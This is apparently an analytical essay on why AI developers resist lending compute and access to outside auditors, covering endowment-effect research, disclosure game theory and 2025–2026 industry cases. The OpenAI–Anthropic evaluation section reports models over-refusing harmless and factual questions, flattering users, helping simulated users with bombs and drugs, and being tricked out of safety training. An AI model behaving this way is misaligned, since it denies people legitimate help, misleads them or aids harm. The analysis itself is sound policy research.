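Loss aversion alone is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. In one survey, hunters would have paid $247 on average to prevent the destruction of a duck habitat but wanted $1,044 to accept it. When another survey asked shoppers what discount would persuade them to buy an insecticide that caused one more injury of each of two kinds per 10,000 bottles, 77 per cent said they would not buy it at any price. The 1991 review suggests that people feel far more responsible for a risk they choose to take on than for one they fail to remove. Some people can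 also ask for more in protest, because they regard an offer of money for clean air or a natural landscape as a bribe.

Estimates of *λ* itself are less extreme, averaging just under 2 in a 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Brown and colleagues. Many of those estimates come from choices between gambles, and it is unclear whether people who more strongly dislike losing a bet are also more reluctant to sell a mug. Among 660 customers of a car manufacturer, the two were strongly correlated. Surveys of the general population found a robust endowment effect for lottery tickets but no such correlation.

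### The Plott and Zeiler dispute

In 2005 the economists Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler eliminated the gap by changing the procedure. They thought participants might not understand how the random price worked and might buy low and sell high out of habit. They explained the method at length, kept decisions anonymous and gave paid practice rounds with lottery tickets. In their pooled data on 74 people, buyers offered slightly more for a mug than sellers asked, though the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that earlier gaps were "symptomatic of subjects' misconceptions about the nature of the experimental task".

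Kahneman and colleagues used the voucher markets to rule out confusion. Plott and Zeiler replied that vouchers showed no gap under either the old procedure or their own, while mugs showed a gap only under the old one. Trading vouchers correctly therefore did not prove that people understood how to price a mug.

Two years later Plott and Zeiler studied Knetsch's swaps, which are hard to misunderstand. They suspected that students saw the mug as a gift, or took being given it as a hint that it was the better item. When they made clear that chance had decided who got what, stopped stressing ownership and had people choose privately on a form, the reluctance to swap disappeared or nearly did.

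Ericson and Fuster's review covers the replies in detail. Andrea Isoni and colleagues randomly assigned people to the old procedure or the new one and found no significant gap for mugs in either. They had paid everyone an attendance fee, and suggested that people spend such money more freely, which would raise buyers' offers. If so, Plott and Zeiler's fees, rather than their training, may have closed the gap. Isoni and colleagues also found that a gap for lottery tickets persisted in the practice rounds, including in Plott and Zeiler's own data. Plott and Zeiler replied that irrational choices and mistaken beliefs about the odds contaminated the lottery results.

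When Winston Koh and Wei-Kang Wong used a procedure very close to Plott and Zeiler's but dropped the practice rounds, a smaller but significant gap reappeared. Knetsch and Wong let participants hold an item while telling them that they did not yet own it, and the participants were very reluctant to exchange it. Because they did not own the item, holding it and hearing the choice described as "giving up" may matter more than legal ownership.

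### Where the debate stands

Few researchers now deny that the gap appears in many ordinary experiments or claim that it is a fixed feature of ownership. They mainly disagree about its cause. *Experimental tests of the endowment effect and the Coase theorem* (List, 2020) reviews thirty years of work on the 1990 paper and finds evidence that supports the paper's original conclusions and evidence that refutes some of them. In List's own field studies, the effect faded among experienced traders.

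Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick proposed in 2012 that owners ask for more than buyers offer because they want to avoid a bad deal, an explanation that the research blog Data Colada finds convincing. Suppose a mug is worth $3 to its owner and sells for $6 in the shop. The owner refuses $4 because the mug sells for more, but as a buyer would offer no more than $3, so a gap between selling and buying prices appears without loss aversion. The Cornell owners' median of $5.25, close to the shop price, fits this account. Knetsch's swaps fit less well, because his mugs sold for $4.95 and the chocolate for around $6. A swap was a good deal for the mug holders, but 89 per cent refused.

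The marketing scholar David Gal suspects that inertia explains the endowment effect. He ran a version of the mug experiment as a graduate student in 2003 and got the usual result, but he told Undark (*Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion*, 2021) that most participants "just didn't really care very much". People who are nearly indifferent may keep what they have because trading requires a decision. Inertia would also explain why pen owners kept their pens without rating them more highly.

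These alternatives weaken the mug experiments as evidence for loss aversion. Collins, in *The case against loss aversion*, accepts that the endowment effect is weak evidence at best, but points out that the case for loss aversion rarely depends on that effect alone. Ericson and Fuster still consider loss aversion the leading explanation, provided it allows for several reference points at once, such as current ownership, past ownership, expectations and physical closeness.

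The explanations predict different behaviour. An owner who is avoiding a bad deal should sell readily above the market price. One who keeps the object out of inertia should sell once the offer is large enough to be worth considering, while a loss-averse owner should hold out for about twice what the object is worth. If expectations set the reference point, an owner who always planned to give the object up should ask for no premium.

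## Whether the endowment effect explains developers' reluctance

If AI developers value their compute the way students valued their mugs, they will refuse some loans that would have left them better off. Their reluctance would then have a cause separate from secrets, bad publicity and the price of chips. The argument needs four premises:

1. The endowment effect applies to compute.
2. Managers show the effect when they decide for a company.
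3. Lending compute feels like losing it.
4. Developers are more reluctant than ordinary costs and risks would make them.

No published study appears to have measured the endowment effect in AI developers, so applying it to them is an inference. The closest evidence comes from students trading mugs and bargaining chips, and from sports card collectors.

### Whether compute resembles money or a mug

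Owners of the 1990 vouchers showed no endowment effect, since they only had to compare two sums of money. Kahneman and colleagues thought this comparison would fail if owners did not know what the item was worth. A footnote in their paper gives some support for this. They had 26 pairs of students bargain over mugs and then over envelopes containing an uncertain amount of money. Without an endowment effect, about 13 of each should have changed hands, but the students traded six mugs and five envelopes.

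In *Buying and selling exchange goods*, van Dijk and van Knippenberg (1996) tested this directly by giving half of 66 students at Leiden University a bargaining chip that they could later cash in. An exchange good is something people hold to trade or spend, and the chip had no other use. Some students knew that it was worth exactly 3.50 guilders, or about $1.93. Others knew only that a chance draw would set its value between 1.75 and 5.25 guilders. Owners and non-owners marked the prices at which they would trade, knowing that a random draw would set the actual price.

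| Cash value of the chip | Sellers' average price | Buyers' average price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 3.50 guilders | 3.56 | 3.25 | 1.10 |
| Uncertain, 1.75 to 5.25 guilders | 3.97 | 2.87 | 1.38 |

The gap was statistically significant for the uncertain chip but not for the fixed chip. Sellers expected the uncertain chip to bring in 3.27 guilders on average and buyers expected 3.34, so sellers were not more optimistic. Dislike of risk could explain why buyers offered less than they expected the chip to bring in, but it should have made sellers accept less than they expected too, and they asked for more.

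Developers sell tokens at a posted price, so tokens are like a merchant's stock, which owners give up without a sense of loss. The chip-hours that a research team uses for its own experiments are different, because their value depends on what the experiments find, and even their market price is uncertain.

The endowment effect also depends on scarcity. Kahneman and colleagues argue that an owner will readily sell an item if a perfect substitute is available for less, and that the effect is nearly certain when someone bought a thing to use and cannot easily replace it, such as a ticket to a sold-out event. Research chips fitted that description fairly well during the chip shortage of 2026. When a developer can rent identical hours elsewhere, the effect should be weaker.

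The premise is therefore plausible for research chips in a shortage but weak for tokens, which developers mostly lend. A large grant of tokens can still reduce research capacity when the servers are full. Even then, the Dutch result suggests a premium well below that in the mug experiments, where ownership doubled the price.

### Whether managers show the effect

Kahneman and colleagues predicted that even firms would show endowment effects for things they acquire by historical accident, such as airport landing rights or pollution permits. They pointed to firms that keep divisions and factories they would never consider buying. Share prices often rise when such firms finally sell. But these examples were not experiments, and managers might also keep a weak division because running a bigger company brings them more pay and status.

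The closest experiment is evidence against the endowment effect as an explanation. In *Endowment Effects Within Corporate Agency Relationships*, Arlen, Spitzer and Talley (2002) tested people in the role of agents, who act on behalf of someone else, as a company's managers do. Participants imagined working for a company called Acme, and the decision to keep or part with a university mug became part of their wage negotiation (Arlen and Talley, *Experimental Law and Economics*, 2008). Those who started with a mug did not value it significantly more than those who started without one.

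The researchers worried that participants might no longer have felt entitled to the mug once they worked for an employer who seemed to want it. So in another version, Acme offered a higher wage without the mug or a lower wage with it, and seemed not to care which contract the employee chose. Again the endowment effect did not appear. Arlen and colleagues suggest that agents see an entitlement mainly in terms of what they can exchange it for, which would make a mug more like a voucher.

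The experiment differs from a compute loan because participants weighed a mug against their own imagined pay, whereas a manager who lends chips gives up something that belongs to the company. Arlen and Talley also warn that an experiment on law students may be a poor guide to the decisions of chief executives. They think people probably use several decision processes, and that the setting determines which one dominates. If so, the result shows that the endowment effect can vanish in a business setting, but not that it always will. They conclude that lawmakers should not base legal policy on the assumption that the effect is present.

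Trading experience also weakens the endowment effect. List reported in 2003 that sports card collectors showed the effect, but that it faded among those who traded regularly. A year later he offered people from the same market a choice involving mugs and chocolate bars, and those who made eleven or more card trades a month showed less of the effect there too. Because people who don't get attached to things may be the ones who take up trading, List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, ran a field experiment that gave people trading experience instead of comparing those who already had it with those who did not. The experience alone was enough to remove the effect.

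A developer's employees differ in how much trading experience they have. The staff who price tokens and sign contracts for computing power are experienced traders, while a research leader may use an allowance of chips and rarely trade any. An executive with no attachment to the chips could agree to lend them and then meet resistance from the team that has to give them up. The endowment effect might therefore influence developers through internal arguments over allocation, even if the person who signs the agreement doesn't feel it.

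### Whether a loan feels like a loss

The mug experiments on the endowment effect had people sell mugs, not lend them. A developer that lends 300 chips for a week gets the chips back but not the week of computing time. Whether this feels like a loss depends on whether people at the developer think of themselves as owning the chips or the computing time, and on what they had planned to use that time for.

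| Capacity | Ordinary cost of lending it | Likely sense of loss |
|---|---|---|
| In use | High, because the loan displaces customers or experiments | Strong, because a team gives up hours it is using |
| Idle | Close to nothing | Uncertain, because a team controls the chips but has no plan for the hours |
| On order | The value of whatever the developer would have run later | Weak, unless a team has already planned around it |

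When a developer refuses to lend chips that are in use, the opportunity cost is enough to explain the refusal. Refusing to lend idle chips would be better evidence of an endowment effect, because that explanation doesn't apply. But an observer would still have to rule out that the developer was keeping the chips in reserve in case others failed, which is valuable even if the spare chips are never used.

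Compute that a developer has ordered but not yet received is the most promising kind for auditors. In informal pilot experiments, Kahneman and colleagues found that the endowment effect was weaker when people had only a right to receive a good later, and more consistent when they physically held it. Legal ownership and possession usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one matters. Reb and Connolly (2007) therefore varied the two separately in *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect*. The earlier finding that people were reluctant to give up an item they held but did not own suggests that possession matters on its own. When a cluster is still in a supplier's warehouse, the developer does not possess it and nobody uses it in their daily work.

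But a plan can make a team feel it owns compute before the compute arrives. If expectations set the reference point, as Kőszegi and Rabin proposed, a team that has been promised a new cluster will feel that getting only part of it is a loss. Kahneman and colleagues note that people's reference points often include informal arrangements they expect to continue, so a team that has had 300 chips every week for a year may regard them as its own even if no rule entitles it to them. If a developer sets aside compute for audits before dividing up the rest, no team has reason to feel that something was taken from it. Several proposals for pledging future compute use this idea.

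### Whether there is reluctance left to explain

The endowment effect poorly explains why developers have lent tokens more readily than they have shared internal information or given up control over publication. If attachment to compute were the main obstacle, the reverse should be true, because a developer still has a document after showing it to an auditor.

Defenders of the theory could reply that developers also hold control over their information, and that giving up control feels like a loss. Kahneman and colleagues extend their account beyond objects to "concession aversion", a reluctance to accept a worse position on any single term of an agreement. In their example, some older airlines had to fly certain planes with three pilots, while newer airlines needed only two because they negotiated without an earlier agreement in place. A developer used to deciding what the world learns about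 its models might resist giving auditors editorial independence in the same way, even if the agreement as a whole were good for it.

This reply is reasonable, but the ordinary fear of leaks and lawsuits would already make developers behave the same way. To show that attachment adds anything, one would need to know how reluctant a developer should be without it, and nobody knows this precisely. In the earlier example, the total cost of a loan ranged from $650,000 to $7.4 million depending on two guessed probabilities. Doubling the compute's value would add $300,000, less than a twentieth of that range.

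Loss aversion comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, but another part of that theory may explain the pattern better. As Arlen and Talley summarise it, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. In the example, a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak meant an expected loss of $500,000. If the managers treated that chance as 0.5 per cent, they would act as if the expected loss were $2.5 million. The extra $2 million is almost seven times what doubling the value of the compute would add to the apparent cost. This bias would also explain why developers guard information and not tokens. Nobody has measured it in AI developers either, and the 0.5 per cent figure is invented.

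The public record could still miss some attachment to compute, because developers rarely announce refusals and the record contains few requests for large blocks of research chips. The evidence that developers part with compute easily is about tokens, the form of compute for which the theory predicts the least reluctance.

### Adding an ownership premium

The lending condition can take the endowment effect into account with one more term:

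*B > h·v + s·w + p·L + q·D + E*

*E* is the ownership premium, the extra amount a developer asks for compute because it already owns it. If *k* is the owner's price for a chip-hour divided by the price the same person would put on it without owning it, then *E = (k − 1)·h·v*. The table shows what the experiments would imply for the loan in the example, which had $300,000 of compute and cost $2.9 million in total.

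| If compute behaves like | *k* | *E* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip with a fixed cash value | 1 | $0 | $2,900,000 |
| A chip with an uncertain cash value | 1.38 | $115,000 | $3,015,000 |
| A good whose value doubles with ownership | 2 | $300,000 | $3,200,000 |
| A mug, comparing sellers with choosers | 2.28 | $385,000 | $3,285,000 |

Even the largest premium adds only 13 per cent. The figure for the uncertain chip is probably too high, because it comes from comparing sellers with buyers, and the buyers may have offered less because they disliked the risk.

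A premium of this size changes the decision only when the audit is worth slightly more than it costs. For example, with *E* at $300,000, the developer would refuse the audit worth $3 million and give up a gain of $100,000.

The premium matters more for loans that carry little risk. Suppose a university group wants the same 50,000 chip-hours and 200 staff hours to study a model whose weights anyone can download. The study could leak few secrets, and others could find the same faults without the developer's help, so the cost is close to the $400,000 of compute and staff time. A developer that values the study at $500,000 should agree, but the premium makes the loan seem to cost $700,000, so the developer refuses. If the endowment effect harms outside testing, it is more likely to do so here than in audits of secret models.

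The premium is also hard for an outsider to detect, because in the condition, *E* = $300,000 has exactly the same effect as a rise in *v* from $6 to $12 an hour. If a developer turns down $8 an hour, its managers may be overvaluing chips, or they may have an experiment worth $12 an hour to run on them.

If the premium is real, telling managers about it may not help much. Arlen and Tontrup found that people can be aware of the endowment effect without changing their preference. Changing the form of the request seems more promising, and would also test whether the premium is real.

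### Tests that could separate the explanations

A developer could repeat the owners-and-choosers experiment with its own research leaders. It would pick half of them at random, add 1,000 chip-hours to their allowance for the following month, and ask each how much extra project funding they would need to give the hours back. The other half would say, for each amount of funding, whether they would rather have the money or 1,000 chip-hours. Both groups would end up with either the hours or the money, and random selection would make their projects equally valuable on average, so a higher price among the owners than the choosers would be an ownership premium and not an opportunity cost. The developer would have to honour one of the choices at random so that the leaders had a reason to answer truthfully.

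Auditors could test whether possession makes developers more reluctant to share compute by comparing requests for chips they already have with requests for chips on order. Suppose that in January an auditor wants chip-hours for use in March. It asks some teams, chosen at random, for hours on a cluster that is already running, and asks the others for the same number of hours on an identical cluster due in February. Both groups should be giving up about as much, since they would lend the same type of chip at the same time. If teams agree more often to share the cluster they don't yet have, possession probably explains the difference. The auditor would need to ask before anyone had planned how to use the new cluster. Comparing a loan today with a loan next year would be a weaker test, because people find it easier to promise things far in the future and because chip prices may change.

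Another test is for the auditor to replace the hours it borrows with the same number on identical rented chips, in the same week. This should leave the developer with as much compute as before and remove the sense of loss. Van Dijk and van Knippenberg give the example of someone who would not sell a chocolate bar but might happily swap it for one and a half bars, because the gain is obvious. Their later experiment, *Trading wine* (van Dijk and van Knippenberg, 1998), gave people a bottle of wine and offered to exchange it for a different one. The results supported their prediction that the endowment effect depends on how comparable the two goods are. A developer that turned down an exact or slightly more generous replacement would have to be worried about something other than compute.

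To distinguish ordinary cost from attachment, the auditor could offer some teams replacement hours and others enough cash to rent the same hours and cover the trouble of arranging it. Offering only replacement wouldn't work, since both explanations predict that the developer will accept. If chips are available to rent, a manager concerned only with cost should be about equally happy with either offer, while a manager attached to the hours should prefer the replacement and hold out for more cash.

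| Request | Ordinary cost is the obstacle | Attachment to compute is the obstacle | Fear of leaks or findings is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on a cluster not yet delivered, instead of one in use | No more willing | More willing | No more willing |
| Identical hours returned in the same week | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Cash to rent identical hours | Accepts | Holds out for more | Refuses |
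| A review of documents that uses no compute | Accepts if it takes little staff time | Accepts | Refuses |

The last row needs no experiment because auditors already make such requests. Developers' caution about internal information suggests that fear of leaks or of what auditors might find is often the main obstacle.

Developers will have several motives at once, so the tests would need to measure how much each change in the request alters the rate of agreement. There are too few large developers to compare companies, so the comparison would have to be between teams or requests within one company. That may be feasible, because the Dutch experiment detected its gap with 66 people, and a large developer may well have that many who manage some compute. But the developer would have to consent, and someone other than the auditor or the managers would have to choose the teams at random.

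## How competition between developers changes willingness

The lending condition describes a developer that decides alone, but rivals affect most of the terms in that condition. A leak does more damage when a competitor can use it, and customers' trust matters more when they could easily buy elsewhere. The value of lending also depends on whether rivals lend.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to be open or closed. An open developer lets outside auditors examine its models and publish what they find, and a closed one does not. The invented numbers below show how well each developer does, with A's result first.

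| | B is open | B is closed |
|---|---|---|
| A is open | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is closed | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If two competing developers both give outside auditors access, the public trusts AI companies more and both developers do fairly well. If neither does, they miss out on that trust but expose no secrets. If only one does, it pays for the audit, risks leaks and bad press, and may launch late, while its rival takes some of its customers.

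If B is open, A gets 3 by opening and 4 by staying closed. If B is closed, A gets 1 by opening and 2 by staying closed. A therefore does better by staying closed whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both stay closed and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had opened. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a collective-action problem in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off.

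AI companies have described their own position in similar terms. Anthropic explained that it abandoned a safety guarantee on new model releases because unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in a post by Mark on the Effective Altruism Forum. In its charter, OpenAI expresses concern that the last stage of AI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions.

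Now suppose that being open brings a reward *r*, which might come from customers' trust, cheaper insurance or easier dealings with regulators. Two open developers get 3 + *r* each, and a lone opener gets 1 + *r*. Staying closed gives A 4 if B is open and 2 if B is closed, so A does better by opening in either case if *r* > 1. The same is true for B, so both developers open if *r* is 1.5, for example, and both stay closed if it is 0.5.

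The reward may also depend on what the rival does, and then the outcome changes:

- Being the only open developer may be worth more than being one of two. Suppose the reward is 1.5 for a lone opener and 0.5 for each of two. A developer then opens if its rival is closed (2.5 against 2) but stays closed if its rival is open (3.5 against 4). Exactly one of them opens.
- Customers may punish a developer that stays closed after its rival has opened. Suppose there is no reward for opening, but the lone closer loses 1.5 and gets 2.5. A developer now opens if its rival is open (3 against 2.5) and stays closed if its rival is closed (1 against 2). Both open and both closed are stable outcomes. If one developer moves first and expects the other to follow, it compares 3 with 2 and opens.

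Two developers can also agree to give auditors access only if both do. This rules out the outcomes where only one does and leaves a choice between payoffs of 3 and 2. A law binding every developer would do the same without their agreement.

### Why silence can count as bad news

The size of *r* depends on what customers and regulators conclude about a developer that refuses auditors access. The economists Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently argued that when sellers know more than their buyers, buyers should treat silence as a sign of poor quality.

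Suppose many developers have models with safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own model's score and can publish it or say nothing, but cannot lie. Customers value a model at its published score or, if its developer says nothing, at the average score of all the models with unpublished scores.

If no developer published its score, customers would value every model at 50, so every developer with a score above 50 would gain by publishing. Once they do, the unpublished scores average 25, so developers with scores above 25 publish too. This repeats until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. It requires no law, because each developer publishes to avoid being taken for a worse one.

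*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) showed that some firms will stay silent if publishing harms them, for example by revealing something useful to competitors. In the same example, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, suppose publishing loses a developer the equivalent of 20 points. A developer then publishes only if its score minus 20 exceeds the score customers assume for silent developers. If developers scoring below a threshold *t* stay silent, customers assume their average score, *t*/2. A developer at the threshold is indifferent when *t* − 20 = *t*/2, so *t* = 40 and two-fifths of developers stay silent. A developer with a score of 38 would be left with 18 after publishing, while customers would assume a score of 20 if it stayed silent.

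The threshold for publishing is always twice the cost, until the cost reaches 50 and nobody publishes. Customers also learn less when a developer stays silent, because its model might be terrible, or it might be mediocre and not worth the loss of a secret. Fiercer competition can therefore make developers either more or less willing to publish, since it makes customers' good opinion more valuable but also makes secrets more damaging to give away.

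### Which of the theory's conditions hold for AI audits

Unravelling, in which developers all publish their results because customers would take silence as a bad sign, requires that publishing carry little risk. Audits don't meet that condition, because developers fear that auditors will leak trade secrets. This fear corresponds to the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model, and it is a good argument for narrow redactions. If a developer can remove the technical details but not the verdict, it risks less by publishing and customers still learn the result.

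Customers can learn from a developer's silence only if they know it has something to withhold. They can safely assume that every large developer tests its own models, so they learn something when one doesn't share its internal results. They learn much less from silence about outside audits, because the public may never find out that a company refused an audit or walked out of one. If evaluators published their requests and the developers' answers, customers could learn more from a refusal.

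The theory also assumes that developers cannot lie. An outside audit comes closer to meeting this condition than a company's own report, but the developer usually chooses the auditor. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. In their open letter, the evaluators wanted to rule out this kind of tie. Customers who know this have reason to discount a favourable verdict.

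Lastly, customers must agree on what counts as a good audit result. There is no single safety score from 0 to 100, and METR was reluctant to compare the four companies in its risk report, so readers couldn't tell which had the worst findings.

These conditions are only partly met, so the theory predicts what developers have done. They publish a good deal about their models, and those that give fewer outsiders access suffer little for it.

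### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's models, so neither opened its models to outside testing alone. Both published their results on 27 August, Anthropic in Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, and OpenAI in a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025).

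| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Strengths | o3 was often comparable to Anthropic's best public models or better | The models guarded secret instructions well and obeyed them over a user's conflicting requests |
| Weaknesses | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with bombs, drugs and planned attacks | The models were easier than o3 and o4-mini to trick out of their safety training, and refused up to 70 per cent of questions in tests of factual accuracy |

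The two companies tested each other's models, all of which had been on sale for some time, through their public APIs. Each relaxed some of the filters that would have blocked the tests, but neither gave the other's staff access to its internal systems. Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. The companies showed each other their results before publication to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings.

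When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, lending access took few resources and carried little risk. The tests used a modest number of tokens, and OpenAI found them fairly straightforward to run, so they took limited staff time. Because the models were public, a rival could learn little that a paying customer could not. Bad findings also did limited damage to OpenAI, which had launched GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared and could say that it had improved on misuse and flattery. Each company did expose its own tests by running them through the other's servers, but Anthropic was already preparing to release several of its tests publicly.

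The findings also show that customers can't easily rank developers, because each company could point to something its models did better. In Anthropic's tests, o3 was the only model that did not flatter users too much, but it turned down harmless requests most often, in about 4 per cent of the extreme scenarios compared with less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

In an interview about the exchange, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called for AI companies to test one another's models (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). A rival has the expertise to test a model and its own reasons to look hard for faults. But the exchange shows only that two competitors will give each other access to models they already sell.

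Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* cited a Wired report that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive topics such as self-harm. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to reverse-engineer its models or use them to build competing products. Its spokesperson said OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5.

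After Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry. Its communications chief called the decision disappointing "considering our API remains available to them", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

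Anthropic thus refused to sell OpenAI tokens for one purpose while offering them for another. A token takes the same amount of compute either way, so neither the cost of compute nor reluctance to give it up can explain the distinction. Anthropic objected to how OpenAI might use the answers. The distinction is hard to enforce, though, because comparing Claude's responses on self-harm with those of one's own model is both a safety test and a way to improve a product.

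### SpaceX leases compute to Anthropic

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX had absorbed xAI, whose Grok models compete with Claude. Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could receive more than $40 billion over the full term.

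The deal covered all of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis, Tennessee. It gave Anthropic about 220,000 Nvidia chips of several generations, according to Wccftech's *SpaceX locks Google into a $920 million per month compute deal*. The 50,000 chip-hours in the earlier audit example would occupy all of those chips for less than 14 minutes.

SpaceX and Musk gave different reasons for the lease. SpaceX wrote in its S-1 that the deal "allows us to monetize unused compute capacity" (quoted in *Anthropic will pay xAI $1.25 billion per month for compute*, 2026). Musk wrote on social media that he had spent much of a week with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and that he was impressed. He was then content to lease Colossus 1 because his company had already moved its training to the larger Colossus 2. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*,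 Willison (2026) also quotes Musk's condition that SpaceX may take the compute back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", and notes that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm.

Spare capacity is the better-supported motive. A company is legally liable if it misleads investors in an S-1, and Musk also said that xAI no longer needed the site. There was also talk in the industry that Colossus 1's mix of chips was poorly suited to training Grok. SpaceX later signed a similar lease with Google, another AI rival, at $920 million a month from October 2026.

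Musk's week with Anthropic's staff was a kind of safety review, though the reviewer was a competitor and published no findings. Unlike most auditors, Musk had something Anthropic badly needed.

SpaceX's lease to Anthropic is evidence about whether developers are attached to their compute. An owner who feels the endowment effect should be reluctant to part with chips, especially to a rival, yet SpaceX leased out a whole data centre, Colossus 1. The case is weaker because Colossus 1 was partly idle by then, but Anthropic had also booked capacity in Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5.

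The price may include an ownership premium. If the lease had covered only 220,000 chips, Anthropic would be paying about $7.80 per chip-hour, well above the rents for H100s and B200s that summer. The real figure is lower because the payment also covers capacity in Colossus 2, whose size is not public. During a shortage, a buyer may also pay extra for one very large block of chips that is ready to use.

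A lease to a rival and a loan to an auditor look very different in the lending condition.

| Term | Lease to a rival | Loan to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, *B* | $1.25 billion a month | Trust and useful findings, which are hard to price |
| Compute, *h·v* | Low for unused chips | Depends on how busy the developer's servers are |
| Leak, *p·L* | Near zero, because the tenant brings its own model | Can be large, because the auditor sees the developer's model |
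| Damaging finding, *q·D* | None | Can be large |

SpaceX could lease chips to Anthropic without revealing anything about Grok, because the secrets that could leak in a lease belong to the tenant. Shishene Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships, notes in an article for the University of Chicago's ProMarket that a compute provider can see how heavily customers use its machines and when they train new models, and may learn about their architecture and research priorities. A developer that gives an auditor tokens for an unreleased model gives up far less compute but exposes what it most wants to protect.

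The lease therefore suggests that a developer will readily provide compute if it is paid and keeps its secrets. Auditors who ask for free access to a secret model meet neither condition. A request for bare chips at the market price, to study a model whose weights anyone can download, meets both, so it should be easy to grant.

Leases between developers may also make free loans of compute scarcer. Before SpaceX had a tenant, it could have lent spare hours at almost no cost, but now it gives up rent on every hour it lends. Anthropic depends on a competitor that can withdraw with 90 days' notice, so it has a reason to keep some capacity in reserve.

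Jing worries that SpaceX could hurt Anthropic at a critical moment by slowing its service or raising its prices, and that the mere possibility might influence what Anthropic does. Jing also worries that SpaceX might compete less hard, since it now earns money when Anthropic does well. But the lease gave Anthropic more compute when it was short, which probably made the market more competitive in the short run. Jing points to no evidence that SpaceX has misused its position.

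### The September pledges

Amodei has long argued that competition can improve safety. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described Anthropic's strategy as making safety "something on which AI companies compete", and called the result a race to the top. The essay committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators access like an employee's, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require other leading developers to do the same.

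Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, dates both Amodei's essay and Altman's support for the wider plan to 12 September. thezvi stresses that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

This fits the version of the game in which customers punish the last developer to stay closed. Before the pledge, OpenAI had given outsiders less than employee-like access, and its silence would have been conspicuous once its closest rival promised more. Opening first was also less risky for Anthropic if it expected others to follow.

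Both developers might also have opened up in response to the same pressure. The Hugging Face attack had embarrassed OpenAI in July, and a week of public alarm had followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the danger of AI. The alarm probably raised *r* for everyone, which would also explain how Anthropic went from rejecting unilateral commitments to making one. But the timing and wording of Altman's promise make it hard to believe that OpenAI would have offered the same access that day without Amodei's essay.

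Amodei's appeal to governments implies that *r* is not high enough for every developer. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the appeal, since a rule that made rivals match it would remove the advantage they gain by being closed.

Competition of this kind works best on things the public can see. A promise is easy to make and visible at once, but the quality of the access becomes visible only months later, if at all. OpenAI's agreements in November gave evaluators less than Altman had promised. A developer can therefore gain some of *r* from a pledge before providing the access, and competition will push rivals harder to match the announcement than to match the access.

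### Safety hoarding

A reputation for safety can also give a developer a reason to keep others from becoming safer. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post by a participant in the MATS research programme, calls this "safety hoarding". Its writer is confident that large developers keep some safety research to themselves but much less sure why, and suggests several commercial motives:

- Business customers may pay more for the only safe model.
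- If regulation tightens, a developer that already has the necessary techniques will comply sooner than its rivals.
- A technique may be too expensive to use, and publishing it would invite the question of why the developer doesn't.
- Publishing a problem without a solution draws bad press.

Much of the evidence is anecdotal. The post cites a former OpenAI employee who said that most of the company's safety work is unpublished, and a 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A current OpenAI researcher disagreed, saying that most of its research on extinction risks is published. Two Anthropic researchers told the writer that they were generally free to publish, although writing up results takes time. The writer thinks ordinary reasons like this probably explain most of the unpublished work.

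The clearest parallel is the self-driving car industry. Researchers who interviewed people in that industry in 2025 found that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One interviewee called data "the new gold". But self-driving car companies have to show that their cars are safe before they can sell rides, so safety knowledge helps their sales more directly than it helps those of AI developers.

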